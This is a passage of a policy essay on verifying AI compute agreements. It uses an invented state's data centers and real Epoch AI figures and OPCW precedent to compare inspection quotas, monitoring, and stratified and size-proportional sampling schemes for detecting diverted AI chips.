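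The state can weaken either kind of quota because it decides how many facilities to list. If it listed its 40 small sites as 200 halls, a fixed quota of ten visits would cover only 4% of the entries, while a 10% quota would rise to 26 visits. Under a percentage quota, however, the state could reduce the number of visits by merging sites. Moving the small sites' chips into the largest sites would cut the 10% quota to six visits, and inspectors would still have the same million chips to check.

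An AI agreement could avoid both problems by linking the quota to chips, for example by allowing one visit a year for every 100,000 declared. The invented state would then have ten visits a year, or 20 if its stock doubled, however it drew the boundaries of its facilities. A state could reduce its quota only by declaring fewer chips, and it would have to leave out 100,000 to avoid a single visit. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a different formula for some chemical plants: a small fixed number plus a percentage, up to a cap for each state.

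### When the visits run out

Once a state has hosted its tenth visit of the year, it can refuse an eleventh until the next year begins, so it knows that no inspectors will come before then. If the tenth visit is in late August, an operator has four months to move chips elsewhere and bring them back by January.

The inspectorate can hold a visit back until December so that the state remains at risk of inspection all year. The risk is only of one more visit, however, and if every facility is equally likely to be chosen, that visit has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching any given one. Spreading the visits over the year also helps keep the state at risk.

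Running out of visits is worse if urgent inspections count against the same quota, as in the CFE Treaty. An inspectorate that had used its ten visits by October could not act on a whistleblower's report in November. A small separate quota for urgent cases would solve this and let the inspectorate use all its routine visits without saving some for emergencies.

### Few visits with continuous monitoring

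Monitoring facilities between visits is an alternative to visiting more often. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), a blog post from a two-day research event at Uppsala, recommends this for AI based on the Alva Myrdal Centre's database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

In the database, 95% of the mechanisms in two-party treaties have the parties inspect each other. Inspectors from an international institution are used in 4.9% of the mechanisms in two-party treaties and 47.4% of those in treaties among many states. These inspectors use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the other party. All ten clauses that forbid interfering with the other side's satellites and similar surveillance are in two-party treaties.

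From this, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new international inspectorate with three layers:

- a global monitoring network that would collect data on power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with data that operators volunteer
- on-site inspections in response to anomalies or a state's request, as well as routine visits to the most important facilities
- challenge inspections that unusual computing activity would trigger automatically, because states are often unwilling to accuse a country with a powerful protector

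The figures support this design less than the post suggests. More than half of the mechanisms in treaties among many states do not use institutional inspectors, and the CFE Treaty is an example. The figures also show only how often negotiators chose each method, not how well it worked or how many visits it involved.

The better argument for continuous monitoring is that a one-day visit leaves the other 364 days of the year unobserved, and that most of the invented state's facilities would get no visit in a given year. The INF Treaty combined its small quota of visits with permanent monitoring. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

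Permanently monitoring the largest sites would also free up visits for the rest. With selection proportional to size, half of the invented state's ten visits go to its five very large sites every year. If monitoring replaced those visits, all ten could go to the other 95 facilities. The yearly chance of a visit would double, from 20% to 40% for a large site, from 4% to 8% for a medium one and from 1% to 2% for a small one.

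But a data center is harder to monitor than a missile factory. A missile needs a long truck or a railcar, whereas a chip fits in a backpack, so inspectors at the gate would have to search far more than large vehicles. Permanent monitoring also takes much more inspector time than visits do. Thirty inspectors at one gate spend 10,950 inspector-days there in a year, while ten one-day visits by teams of ten take 100.

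Remote data is cheaper but may miss small diversions. Removing 1,000 chips from a site with 100,000 would lower its power use by about 1%, which ordinary changes in workload could easily hide. Power data also cannot show which chips are in the building. Inspectors would still need to read serial numbers and check the sensors for tampering in person.

Automatic triggers could also use up the quota. If one facility in ten set off a false alarm each year, responding to them would take all ten of the invented state's visits and leave none for random selection. A state that kept its power use and network traffic steady would then have little reason to expect inspectors. An agreement that uses triggers should therefore reserve a fixed number of visits for random selection and set a separate quota for visits triggered by alarms.

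## Grouping facilities and chips before the draw

With only ten visits a year, inspectors could miss a whole company by chance. Suppose one operator runs ten of the invented state's 100 facilities. If every facility has the same chance of selection, there is a 33% chance that a year's visits include none of that operator's sites. The inspectorate can prevent this with stratified sampling, treating each operator's facilities as a group, or stratum, and reserving one visit a year for each group.

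Grouping can also make estimates more accurate. Suppose one operator runs 20 of the 100 facilities and 5% of the chips are missing from each, while nothing is missing from the other 80. Assume for simplicity that all facilities are the same size and that inspectors measure the shortfall perfectly at each one they visit. The true shortfall is 1%. A plain draw of ten facilities includes two of the operator's on average, but about one draw in ten includes none, and the inspectorate would estimate that nothing is missing. About one in nine includes four or more, which gives an estimate of 2% or higher. A stratified draw always takes two facilities from the operator's 20 and eight from the rest, so the estimate is 1% every time.

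Grouping improves accuracy only if the groups differ. If every operator had lost 1% of its chips, it would not matter how many facilities came from each.

### Dividing the sample among the groups

The simplest method is proportional allocation, which gives each group a share of the sample equal to its share of the whole:

n_h = n × N_h / N

Here n is the total number of checks, N is the number of chips, and n_h and N_h are the same quantities for group h. The inspectorate needs only the size of each group, which it can get from the declaration.

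Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman set out in 1934, also takes account of how much the members of each group differ:

n_h = n × (N_h × S_h) / (N_1 × S_1 + N_2 × S_2 + …)

S_h is the standard deviation within group h. A chip is either present or missing, so S_h = √(p_h × (1 − p_h)), where p_h is the share of the group's chips that are missing. If every check uses the same resources, this allocation gives the most accurate estimate possible with n checks.

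Neyman allocation depends on p_h, which is what the inspectorate is trying to find out. The inspectorate could use last year's results, but if inspectors found nothing missing in a group, the formula would give that group no checks this year, and the state could take chips from it without being detected. An inspectorate that uses Neyman allocation therefore needs a minimum number of checks for every group. In the first year it has no results, so it would have to start with proportional allocation or a guess at p_h.

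### Operators and regions

Every facility has a location and usually a single operator, so the inspectorate can group facilities by region and by operator when choosing which to visit.

Operator is probably the better of the two. A company tends to use the same inventory system and managers at all its sites, so those sites are likely to have the same errors or the same scheme for diverting chips. Ownership is also concentrated enough to keep the number of groups manageable. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 25%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). If a worldwide inspectorate divided ten visits in proportion to computing power, Google would get two or three, the other four companies would share four or five,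 and everyone else would share about three.

The inspectorate has to decide who counts as the operator. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, not to the customer, and notes that some data centers have several owners. The most useful choice for counting chips is the company that runs the building and keeps its inventory. In a shared hall, the operator could be the company with the most chips there.

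Grouping by region helps if something local affects the risk, such as weak customs checks at a nearby border. For export controls, the regions could be whole countries, such as Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* lists these as the five countries for which the November 2026 US rule requires licenses to limit diversion.

The inspection quotas in an international agreement would probably determine how many visits each country receives. Equal quotas would be hard to reconcile with allocating visits in proportion to computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so proportional allocation would give the United States about seven of every ten visits and China one.

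Regions within a country need to be fairly large. Grouping by US state, for example, would use many visits on states with only a few facilities. Of the big US sites that Epoch AI tracks, 14 are in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa.

### Chip generations

Chip generation is a poor way to group facilities, because one building often holds several generations. Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis that SpaceXAI owns and Anthropic uses, has about 150,000 Nvidia H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 of the newer B200s, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). If the inspectorate classified the site by its most common chip, it would put the B200s in a group of older chips, although they provide more than a quarter of the site's computing power. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 104,700 Ascend 910C chips and 7,700 of the older 910B, and Epoch AI's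 *AI data centers updates* projects that it will add 75,600 of a newer model.

Sites that mix chip generations are likely to remain common. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the typical life of an Nvidia AI chip at three to six years, while the H100 and B200 first shipped only about two years apart.

The problem does not arise at the second stage, when inspectors choose chips inside the building, because each chip belongs to only one generation. To group the chips by generation, inspectors need an inventory that lists each chip's serial number and type.

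Chip generations differ greatly in performance. The table gives performance in H100-equivalents, which measure how many 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second relative to an H100. Most values follow from the unit and performance totals in Epoch AI's production data.

| Chip | Maker | Typical owners | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | Many companies | 0.32 |
| H100 | Nvidia | Many companies | 1 |
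| B200 | Nvidia | Many companies | about 2.5 |
| TPU v5e | Google | Google | 0.20 |
| TPU v7 | Google | Mostly Google | 2.3 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | Amazon | 0.67 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | Chinese companies | 0.35 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | Chinese companies | 0.77 |

Google uses its own TPU chips and Amazon uses its own Trainium chips, so grouping facilities by operator separates some chip types, but it does not separate old chips from new ones. One company may own both TPU v5e and TPU v7 chips, and a v7 is more than ten times as powerful as a v5e.

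These differences matter if the inspectorate cares more about missing computing power than the number of missing chips. China received 18% of the world's AI chips from 2022 to mid-2026 but less than 10% of their total computing power, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter citing Epoch AI.

### Allocating checks by performance

Suppose a site in the invented state has 15,000 older chips and 5,000 of the newest. Each new chip has three times the performance of an older one, roughly the gap between an A100 and an H100. Inspectors have time for 200 checks on this visit, twice the usual number.

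Proportional allocation by count gives 150 checks to the older chips and 50 to the newest. The inspectorate could instead allocate checks by total performance, which would give each generation 100 because the 5,000 newest chips have the same total performance as the 15,000 older ones.

| How inspectors choose 200 chips | Older chips checked | Newest chips checked | Detection if 2% of the newest (100 chips) are missing | Detection if 2% of the older (300 chips) are missing |
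|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole site | about 150 | about 50 | 63% | 95% |
| Grouped, by count | 150 | 50 | 64% | 95% |
| Grouped, by performance | 100 | 100 | 87% | 87% |

Grouping chips by generation barely improves detection if each group still gets checks in proportion to its number of chips. Moving 50 checks to the newest chips raises the chance of detecting missing ones from 64% to 87%, but lowers the chance of detecting missing older chips from 95% to 87%.

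That seems a good trade, because the state can choose which chips to take. It could gain the same computing power from 100 of the newest chips or from 300 older ones. If inspectors allocate checks by count, the state would do better to take the 100 newest, because fewer chips are easier to move and inspectors are less likely to discover that they are gone. If inspectors allocate checks by performance, the chance of detection is the same either way.

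Allocation by performance can also be a case of Neyman allocation. If the inspectorate wants to estimate missing computing power and expects the same share of each generation to be missing, Neyman's formula gives each generation 100 checks. If it wants to estimate the number of missing chips, the formula gives the same split only if the newest chips are about nine times as likely to be missing (for example, 0.9% versus 0.1%).

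At Colossus 1, the B200s make up 13% of the chips but about 28% of the performance. Allocating 200 checks by chip count would give the B200s 26 checks, while allocating them by performance would give the B200s 55. If 2% of the B200s were missing, the chance of detection would be 41% with 26 checks and 67% with 55.

An agreement would have to define performance before inspectors could use that measure to allocate checks. An H200 counts the same as an H100 when measured in H100-equivalents, although Epoch AI lists the H200 with 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 with 80. A list of ratings would also need regular updates. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of TPUs shipped by Google's partner Broadcom doubled in the third quarter of 2026, while the number shipped rose by only about 65%.

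The state also has a reason to misdescribe its chips. If it planned to remove 100 of the newest chips and declared them as older ones, they would be among 15,100 chips that get about 100 checks, and the chance of detection would fall from 87% to just under 50%. The inspectorate could prevent this by comparing each chip's declared type with the maker's record for its serial number.

### More groups than visits

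Grouping facilities by every factor that might matter can create more groups than inspectors can visit. If the invented state had eight operators, four regions and three chip generations, combining them would make 8 × 4 × 3 = 96 groups, or about one facility per group. Ten visits could reach at most ten groups, so at least 86 would get no visit that year and the guarantee would be lost.

One remedy is to use fewer groups. Leaving chip generation to the second stage reduces the number to 32, and also dropping region reduces it to eight. Eight may still be too many, because inspectors must visit at least two facilities in each group to learn how much they differ and so judge how accurate the estimate is. Ten visits therefore allow at most five groups, such as the four largest operators and everyone else. Inspectors could also group facilities by risk score, but those groups would have to replace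 some of the others.

The other remedy is a systematic draw from a sorted list. The inspectorate sorts the 100 facilities by operator and then by region within each operator, picks a random starting point among the first ten, and takes every tenth facility from there. An operator with 20 facilities gets exactly two visits, an operator with ten gets one, and an operator with five has an even chance of one. Each region also gets roughly its share of visits, without the inspectorate having to fill 32 groups.

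But a fixed list allows only ten possible selections. Once the state knows the first selected facility on the list, it can work out the other nine. To prevent this, the inspectorate could shuffle the facilities within each operator and region before the draw and keep the order secret until the last visit.

### Keeping visited operators at risk

Guaranteeing visits makes them more predictable. If each operator gets exactly one visit a year, an operator visited in February knows that inspectors won't return until January at the earliest. For ten months, the state could take chips from that operator's facilities or use them to fill gaps elsewhere. The last operator on the list knows that its visit must come before the end of the year and can prepare for it.

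An operator that can be visited only once a year is a worse problem than a state that uses up its whole quota. If the inspectorate chooses ten dates at random, the state is safe from inspection for an average of about 33 days between the last visit and the end of the year. An operator with a single visit on a random date is safe for six months on average.

The inspectorate can reduce this problem by drawing some visits from all facilities instead of assigning every visit to a group. With eight operators and ten visits, it could reserve one visit for each operator and draw the other two from all 100 facilities, including any it has already visited. An operator with 12 facilities would have a 23% chance of at least one more visit if both extra visits were still to come.

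That may be too low to deter anyone. If the inspectorate combined the smaller operators to make five groups and guaranteed each group one visit, it would have five visits left to draw from the whole list. The operator's chance of another visit would rise to 48%. But some small operators would lose their guaranteed visit, and the inspectorate could no longer visit every group twice. With so few visits, this still seems the better choice, because a guaranteed visit does little good if the operator can wait until it is over.

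The inspectorate should not announce whether a visit is the operator's reserved visit or an extra one. Otherwise, the operator would know when its reserved visit was over.

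## Giving larger facilities a higher chance of selection

The invented state's five very large sites hold half of its chips. If all 100 facilities have the same chance of selection, a year's ten visits have a 58% chance of missing all five. Selection proportional to size prevents this by giving a site with 100,000 chips a hundred times the chance of a site with 1,000. If inspectors check the same number of chips on every visit, each chip in the country then has the same chance of being checked. But the state can work out which sites inspectors will always visit and which they will almost never visit.

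### How the method developed

Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz, statisticians at the US Census Bureau, developed the basic theory in 1943. According to *Sample survey theory and methods*, they divided a population into strata and drew one cluster from each, giving each cluster a chance of selection proportional to its size. They then sampled within the chosen cluster at a rate that gave everyone in the population the same overall chance of being sampled.

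Their method drew with replacement, so the same cluster could come up twice. An inspectorate making ten such draws from the invented state would select only about eight different facilities on average, and would have a 35% chance of missing any given very large site. In an example in *Sampling with probabilities proportional to size*, 40 draws of farming areas in Kandahar produced only 36 different areas.

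Drawing one facility at a time and removing it from the list prevents repeats but distorts the chances of selection. *On the inclusion probabilities in some unequal probability sampling plans without replacement* (Yu, 2010) proves that the final chances are more even than the sizes used in the draw, and become more even as the sample grows. With ten visits, each of the invented state's very large sites would have roughly a three-in-four chance instead of being certain to be selected.

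Statisticians have proposed more than 50 methods for drawing with unequal chances, according to Berger and Tillé (2009), in *Sampling with Unequal Probabilities*. One of the simplest, which statistical offices use widely, adapts the systematic draw from a sorted list to unequal chances. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on choosing research proposals for funding, sets out the steps, which for facilities would be:

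1. Calculate each facility's selection chance. The chances add up to the number of visits.
2. Lay the chances end to end along a line, in the order of the facility list. With ten visits, the line is ten units long.
3. Draw one random number, u, between 0 and 1.
4. Select the facilities at the points u, u + 1, u + 2 and so on, up to u + 9.

A facility with a selection chance of 0.2 occupies a fifth of a unit, so one of the evenly spaced points falls on it one time in five. No facility occupies more than one unit, so none can be selected twice.

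If the formula gives a facility a chance above 1, the inspectorate sets that chance to 1 and recalculates the others with the remaining visits. With 20 visits to the invented state, for example, the formula would give each very large site a chance of 2. The inspectorate would visit those five sites every time, making them "certain facilities", and divide the other 15 visits among the remaining facilities, which hold 500,000 chips in total. A large site, with 20,000 chips, would then have a chance of 15 × 20,000 / 500,000 = 0.6.

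### Ten visits to the invented state

With ten visits, the chance of a very large site comes to exactly 1, so the inspectorate does not have to recalculate anything.

| Facilities | Number | Selection chance for each | Expected visits | Position on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 to 5 |
| Large | 15 | 0.2 | 3 | 5 to 8 |
| Medium | 40 | 0.04 | 1.6 | 8 to 9.6 |
| Small | 40 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 9.6 to 10 |

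If the list is in order of size and the random number is 0.47, the first five points fall on the five very large sites. The points 5.47, 6.47 and 7.47 select the third, eighth and 13th large sites. The last two, 8.47 and 9.47, select the 12th and 37th medium sites.

Any other random number would also select five very large and three large sites, because those groups occupy whole units of the line. Each year, the ninth point falls on a medium site, and the tenth falls on a medium site if the random number is below 0.6 and on a small one if it is above.

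Ordering the list by size prevents a bad draw, such as one with no large sites, but it leaves only 55 possible selections. *In Search of the Most Balanced Sampling Design* (2026) gives an algorithm for listing them. The selected large sites are always five places apart on the list, so the state can work out the other two from the first. Except for the five very large sites, which inspectors visit every year, two neighbors on the list can never be selected in the same year, which would help an operator that wanted to lend chips from one to the other. *Sampling Designs on Finite Populations with Spreading Control Parameters* (2017) shows that a systematic draw with equal chances also prevents most pairs of sites from being selected together.

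Shuffling the list first allows more pairs of sites to be selected together. *Sampling with Unequal Probabilities and without Replacement* (Hartley and Rao, 1962) works out the theory for a randomly ordered list and shows that sampling from it gives more accurate estimates than drawing with replacement. Shuffling the entire list would lose the guarantee of three large sites. If the inspectorate shuffles only within each size group, it keeps that guarantee, and any two large sites can be selected together.

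The inspectorate could also decide on each facility separately, giving each large site, for example, a one-in-five chance of selection. This is called Poisson sampling, and Berger and Tillé describe it as the most random design for a given set of chances. But the number of visits would vary, and in nearly four years out of ten it would exceed the invented state's quota of ten. The inspectorate could repeat the draw until it had exactly ten facilities, but it would then have to correct for a slight shift in the chances.

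### The same chance for every chip

A chip's overall chance of being checked is the chance that inspectors visit its facility, multiplied by the chance that they pick it once they are there. If a facility has k of the state's N chips, and inspectors make v visits and check m chips on each:

overall chance = (v × k / N) × (m / k) = v × m / N

The size of the facility cancels out. In the invented state, v × m / N is 10 × 100 / 1,000,000, or 1 in 1,000.

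| Facility | Chance of a visit | Chance that inspectors on a visit check a given chip | Overall chance by size | Overall chance if all facilities have equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Large | 0.2 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Medium | 0.04 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 400 |
| Small | 0.01 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

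Statisticians call this a self-weighting sample. Each chip has the same chance of being checked as in Shavit's one-stage design, but inspectors visit ten facilities instead of about 85. If they were equally likely to visit every facility, a chip in a small facility would be a hundred times as likely to be checked as one in a very large facility.

The result holds only if inspectors check the same number of chips on every visit and the inspectorate doesn't have to cap any facility's chance of selection at 1. In the example with 20 visits, chips outside the very large sites would have a 3 in 1,000 chance of being checked, so inspectors would have to check 300 chips at each very large site to match it.

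Even when every chip has the same chance of selection, the chance of detecting a theft depends on where the chips are taken from. Suppose the state takes 1,000 chips. Inspectors will select an average of one missing chip a year, wherever the chips come from. If all 1,000 come from a very large site, the detection probability is 63%, as in the earlier campus example. If the state empties a small site instead, the detection probability is 1%, because inspectors find 100 missing chips in one year out of 100 and none in the other 99.

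### Chips, performance or power as the measure of size

The examples so far measure size by the number of chips. The inspectorate could instead use computing performance, in H100-equivalents, or power capacity, in megawatts. Two real sites, Huawei's in Inner Mongolia and Meta's at Los Lunas, show how much the choice of measure matters. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates, including those on its page *Huawei Horinger* (2026), and its log of updates.

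| Measure of size | Huawei Horinger | Meta Los Lunas | Horinger's chance relative to Los Lunas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 112,400 | 53,100 | 2.1 times |
| Power capacity | 170 MW | 118 MW | 1.4 times |
| Computing performance | 81,000 H100-equivalents | 134,000 H100-equivalents | 0.6 times |

If a worldwide inspectorate drew from a list that included Horinger and Los Lunas, Horinger would be twice as likely as Los Lunas to be inspected under one measure of size and about half as likely under another. Huawei's chips are weaker and provide less computing per megawatt.

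In the United States, too, a site with more power can have less computing performance. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) lists that site at 1,037 megawatts and 818,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824 megawatts and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI ranks sites by performance because it considers this more relevant to AI capabilities than electrical power. The same reasoning applies to an inspectorate concerned about diverted computing power. If it uses performance both to select facilities and to allocate checks inside them, faster chips are more likely to be checked. Under an agreement that limits or counts chips, the inspectorate should use the number of chips instead, because only that gives every chip the same chance of being checked. Electrical power seems the worst basis of the three because it is a poor measure of both performance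 and chip numbers, but outsiders can estimate it.

The measure of size has to be current, whichever one the inspectorate uses. On October 28, 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate for Abilene from 509,000 to 764,000 H100-equivalents, and by the end of November the figure was 1,019,000. With a three-month-old register, a site like this could have half the chance of selection it should have.

### When the state misstates a facility's size

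The state supplies the facility sizes, so it can influence each site's chance of selection. If it declared only 10,000 of the 20,000 chips at a large site, that site's chance of a visit would fall from 20% to about 10%. Inspectors who looked only for chips on the declared list might find all 10,000 in place. To catch the understatement, they would also have to count all the chips in the building.

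Overstating a site's size is riskier for the state. Declaring 20,000 chips at a site that has 1,000 would draw visits there and away from other sites, but inspectors would find that about 95% of the chips they selected did not exist. If the inspectorate measures size by power capacity instead, the state could exaggerate the megawatts of sites it was happy to show, and inspectors would not detect this by checking for missing chips.

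Outside estimates offer a partial check on what facilities declare. Epoch AI estimates a site's power capacity from its visible cooling equipment or, when it knows the chips, from the number and type installed. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. A site that declared only half its chips would probably stand out, but one that left out a fifth would not. If the inspectorate investigated every gap larger than a factor of 1.4, its investigations would include about 20 of every 100 honest facilities.

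Scher and Thiergart note that sites with a mix of chips are harder to assess, because older chips are less energy-efficient and some chips may not be AI chips. Small sites are also hard to find and study. Epoch AI generally tracks sites planned for at least 100 megawatts, enough for roughly 100,000 H100-class chips. In the invented state, only the five very large sites are that big, and inspectors already visit them every year.

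Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors check data center designs, as the IAEA does for nuclear facilities, to make sure there are no hidden rooms for undeclared chips. They also suggest checking suppliers' records for signs that an operator has bought far more equipment than its declared chips need.

### Three rules compared

Instead of selecting facilities in proportion to their size, the inspectorate could give them all equal chances or use a rule in between, such as making the chance proportional to the square root of the number of chips. Under the square-root rule, a site with 100 times as many chips as another would have ten times the chance of a visit.

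| Ten visits to the invented state | By size | By square root of size | Equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance for a very large site | 100% | 42% | 10% |
| Chance for a large site | 20% | 19% | 10% |
| Chance for a medium site | 4% | 8% | 10% |
| Chance for a small site | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| Expected share of chips in visited facilities | 56.7% | 28.3% | 10% |
| Chance of visiting at least one of ten emptied small sites | 10% | 35% | 65% |

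In the last row, each facility is selected independently. With exactly ten visits and equal chances, the figure would be 67%, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison.

Selecting facilities by size covers twice as many chips as the square-root rule and nearly six times as many as giving every facility an equal chance. But if a state emptied ten small sites to get 10,000 chips, there would be a 90% chance that inspectors visited none of them that year. The state could keep its very large sites in order and take chips only from sites that inspectors seldom visit.

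A state that knew the rule would take chips from wherever detection was least likely. The next table shows where that would be, and the probability of detection in one year, if inspectors check 100 chips on each visit.

| Chips taken | By size | By square root of size | Equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% (one small site) | 4% (one small site) | 6% (one very large site) |
| 10,000 | 10% (ten small sites) | 19% (one large site) | 10% (one large or very large site) |
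| 50,000 | 40% (38 small and three medium sites) | 42% (one very large site) | 10% (one very large site) |

By this standard, the square-root rule works best against thefts of 10,000 and 50,000 chips, even though it covers only half as many chips as selection by size. Giving every facility an equal chance works slightly better against a theft of 1,000 chips but badly against large thefts, because the state can take all 50,000 chips from a single building. Selection by size works best if the state cannot choose freely where to take chips, for instance because the operators of small sites would refuse to take part.

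*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes inspecting only the largest clusters, partly because on-site inspections are politically contentious and could expose trade secrets. Inspectors would check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with remote monitoring equipment. In the invented state, visiting the ten largest sites would cover 60% of the chips, the most that ten visits can cover. That is only about three percentage points more than selection by size, and the other 90 facilities would have no chance of a visit.

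### Making the visits harder to predict

Statisticians have long considered rules that favor large units less strongly than selection in proportion to size. *On the Determination of Optimum Probabilities in Sampling* (Hansen and Hurwitz, 1949) called selection in proportion to size only "sometimes profitable" and showed how to find the selection chances that give the most accurate estimate for a fixed cost. *The Theory and Practice of Maximal Brewer Selection with Poisson PRN Sampling* (Kott and Bailey) describes how the US agricultural statistics service makes a farm's chance of selection proportional to its size raised to a power. The power should be between 1/2 (the square-root rule) and 1 (selection in proportion to size). The statistician K.R.W. Brewer considered 3/4 sensible for many surveys.

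The best power for a survey depends on how quickly the unpredictable part of the results grows with size. If it grows more slowly than size, large units need less than a proportional share of the sample. This argument is about accuracy in surveys of units such as farms, which don't set their harvests to mislead the survey, so it doesn't settle which power is best against a state that wants to evade inspection. The chemical weapons inspectorate has used a square-root formula to divide some inspections among countries since 2008, according to Sengupta and Hassan's *Optimal Site Selection Strategy for Inspection Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

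The inspectorate could also keep basing each facility's chance of selection on its size, but set a minimum chance for every facility. Molefe (2022) describes a similar problem in surveys of small areas, where the mathematically optimal design sometimes gives the smallest areas no sample. Simpler designs that sample every area are nearly as accurate.

Raising some sites to a minimum chance of selection leaves fewer visits for others. With a minimum of 3%, the large and medium sites get fewer visits. With a minimum of 5%, only the large sites do, because the medium sites' chance also has to rise, from 4% to 5%. The very large sites are still certain to be selected in both cases. In the fourth row below, the inspectorate cuts each very large site's chance to 80% and gives the visit this saves to the small sites, which raises their chance to 3.5%.

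| Rule | Expected share of chips in visited facilities | Chance of visiting at least one of ten emptied small sites | Chance of visiting a given large site |
|---|---|---|---|
| By size, no minimum | 56.7% | 10% | 20% |
| By size, minimum of 3% | 55.6% | 26% | 17% |
| By size, minimum of 5% | 53.0% | 40% | 7% |
| By size, very large sites cut to 80% | 46.8% | 30% | 20% |
| Size to the power 3/4 | 42.2% | 20% | 21% |

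With only five visits for 95 facilities, any minimum chance of selection leaves the state some way to take chips with little risk of a visit. A minimum of 3% more than doubles the chance of visiting an emptied small site and lowers coverage by only about one percentage point. But the state could respond by taking its 10,000 chips from three medium sites, where the combined chance of a visit would be about 10%, no better than before. With a minimum of 5%, it could take them all from one large site and face only a 7% chance of a visit.

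To do much better, the inspectorate has to make fewer visits to the very large sites, as it would under the square-root rule. This reduces coverage far more, because each visit it gives up would have covered 100,000 chips. A second benefit is that the operators of those sites no longer know that inspectors will come this year.

If the very large sites are still certain to be selected, the inspectorate can vary how many chips it checks there. Suppose inspectors check 50 chips on half of these visits and 150 on the other half, chosen at random. The average is still 100, so the coverage of facilities and each chip's overall chance of being checked stay the same. But if 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips are missing, the detection probability falls from 63% to an average of 59%, because checking 50 extra chips raises the probability less than checking 50 fewer lowers it. Varying the number might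 deter a state that fears the occasional long visit, but it does not improve coverage of the small sites. Inspectors could avoid the loss by always checking at least 100 chips and sometimes 200, which would raise the detection probability on the longer visits to 87%, provided they had the time.

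## Raising the chances of riskier facilities

A facility's size shows how many chips a state could take from it, but not how likely the state is to try. The inspectorate can account for that likelihood by multiplying each facility's size by a risk weight, so that a facility with a weight of 3 has the same chance of selection as one three times as large with a weight of 1. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, has used random draws weighted by risk since 2000. It has found it hard to target risky facilities while spreading visits fairly among countries.

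### What the chemical weapons treaty requires

The OPCW uses these draws for ordinary chemical plants, which make no chemicals on the treaty's control lists but could be used to make ingredients for weapons. A state must declare a site that made more than 200 tonnes of certain organic chemicals in the previous year. It must also declare a plant that made more than 30 tonnes of organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, but inspectors may visit only if the plant made more than 200 tonnes.

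OPCW (2025) reports that 80 states had 4,441 ordinary plants open to inspection at the end of 2024. Inspectors visited 3% of them (137) that year, compared with 39% of the facilities that handle Schedule 1 chemicals, which have little or no use except in weapons. Much of the OPCW's targeting therefore happens before any draw, when its member states approve a budget for each category of facility.

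The treaty text, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, requires the OPCW to select ordinary plants at random, using three weighting factors:

- an equitable geographical distribution of inspections
- what the OPCW's staff know about each plant and its activities
- proposals by member states, on a basis that they would agree later

Under these rules, the treaty also limits inspections of each plant to two a year. A state can receive at most 20 inspections a year, or three plus 5% of its number of declared plants if that is lower. Sites that make Schedule 3 chemicals, which have large-scale civilian uses, are included in the number of plants, and inspections of them count toward the state's maximum.

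### From drawing states to drawing plants

When these inspections began in April 2000, the OPCW drew a state first and then a plant within it. From 2002 to 2007, every state had the same chance of being drawn. Other things being equal, a plant in a state with four plants was therefore 25 times as likely to be selected as a plant in a state with 100.

Member states argued for years about what should replace this method. Sengupta and Hassan list several proposals, including one from the United States and Switzerland in 2004 that would have let states give "nomination points" to plants they wanted inspected. In 2005, a Dutch diplomat proposed combining nomination points with a one-step draw. The states never agreed on how to use their nominations, and in May 2007 the OPCW's Director-General announced a simpler one-step draw without them, starting in January 2008.

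In a one-step draw, the OPCW selects plants directly from the combined list of all states. But the number of plants in a state still affects each plant's chance, through "geographical points":

geographical points of a state = 1 + ½ × √(number of plants in the state)

The state's plants share these points equally. The table assumes that all plants are in one draw and that the state has no Schedule 3 sites.

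| Plants in the state | Geographical points | Points per plant | Most inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 0.16 | 4 |
| 100 | 6 | 0.06 | 8 |
| 340 | 10.2 | 0.03 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 16.8 | 0.017 | 20 |

A state with 100 plants gets three times as many points as a state with four, but that works out to only 0.06 points per plant, compared with 0.5 in the state with four. On geography alone, a plant in the state with four is still about eight times as likely to be selected, down from 25 times under the old rule.

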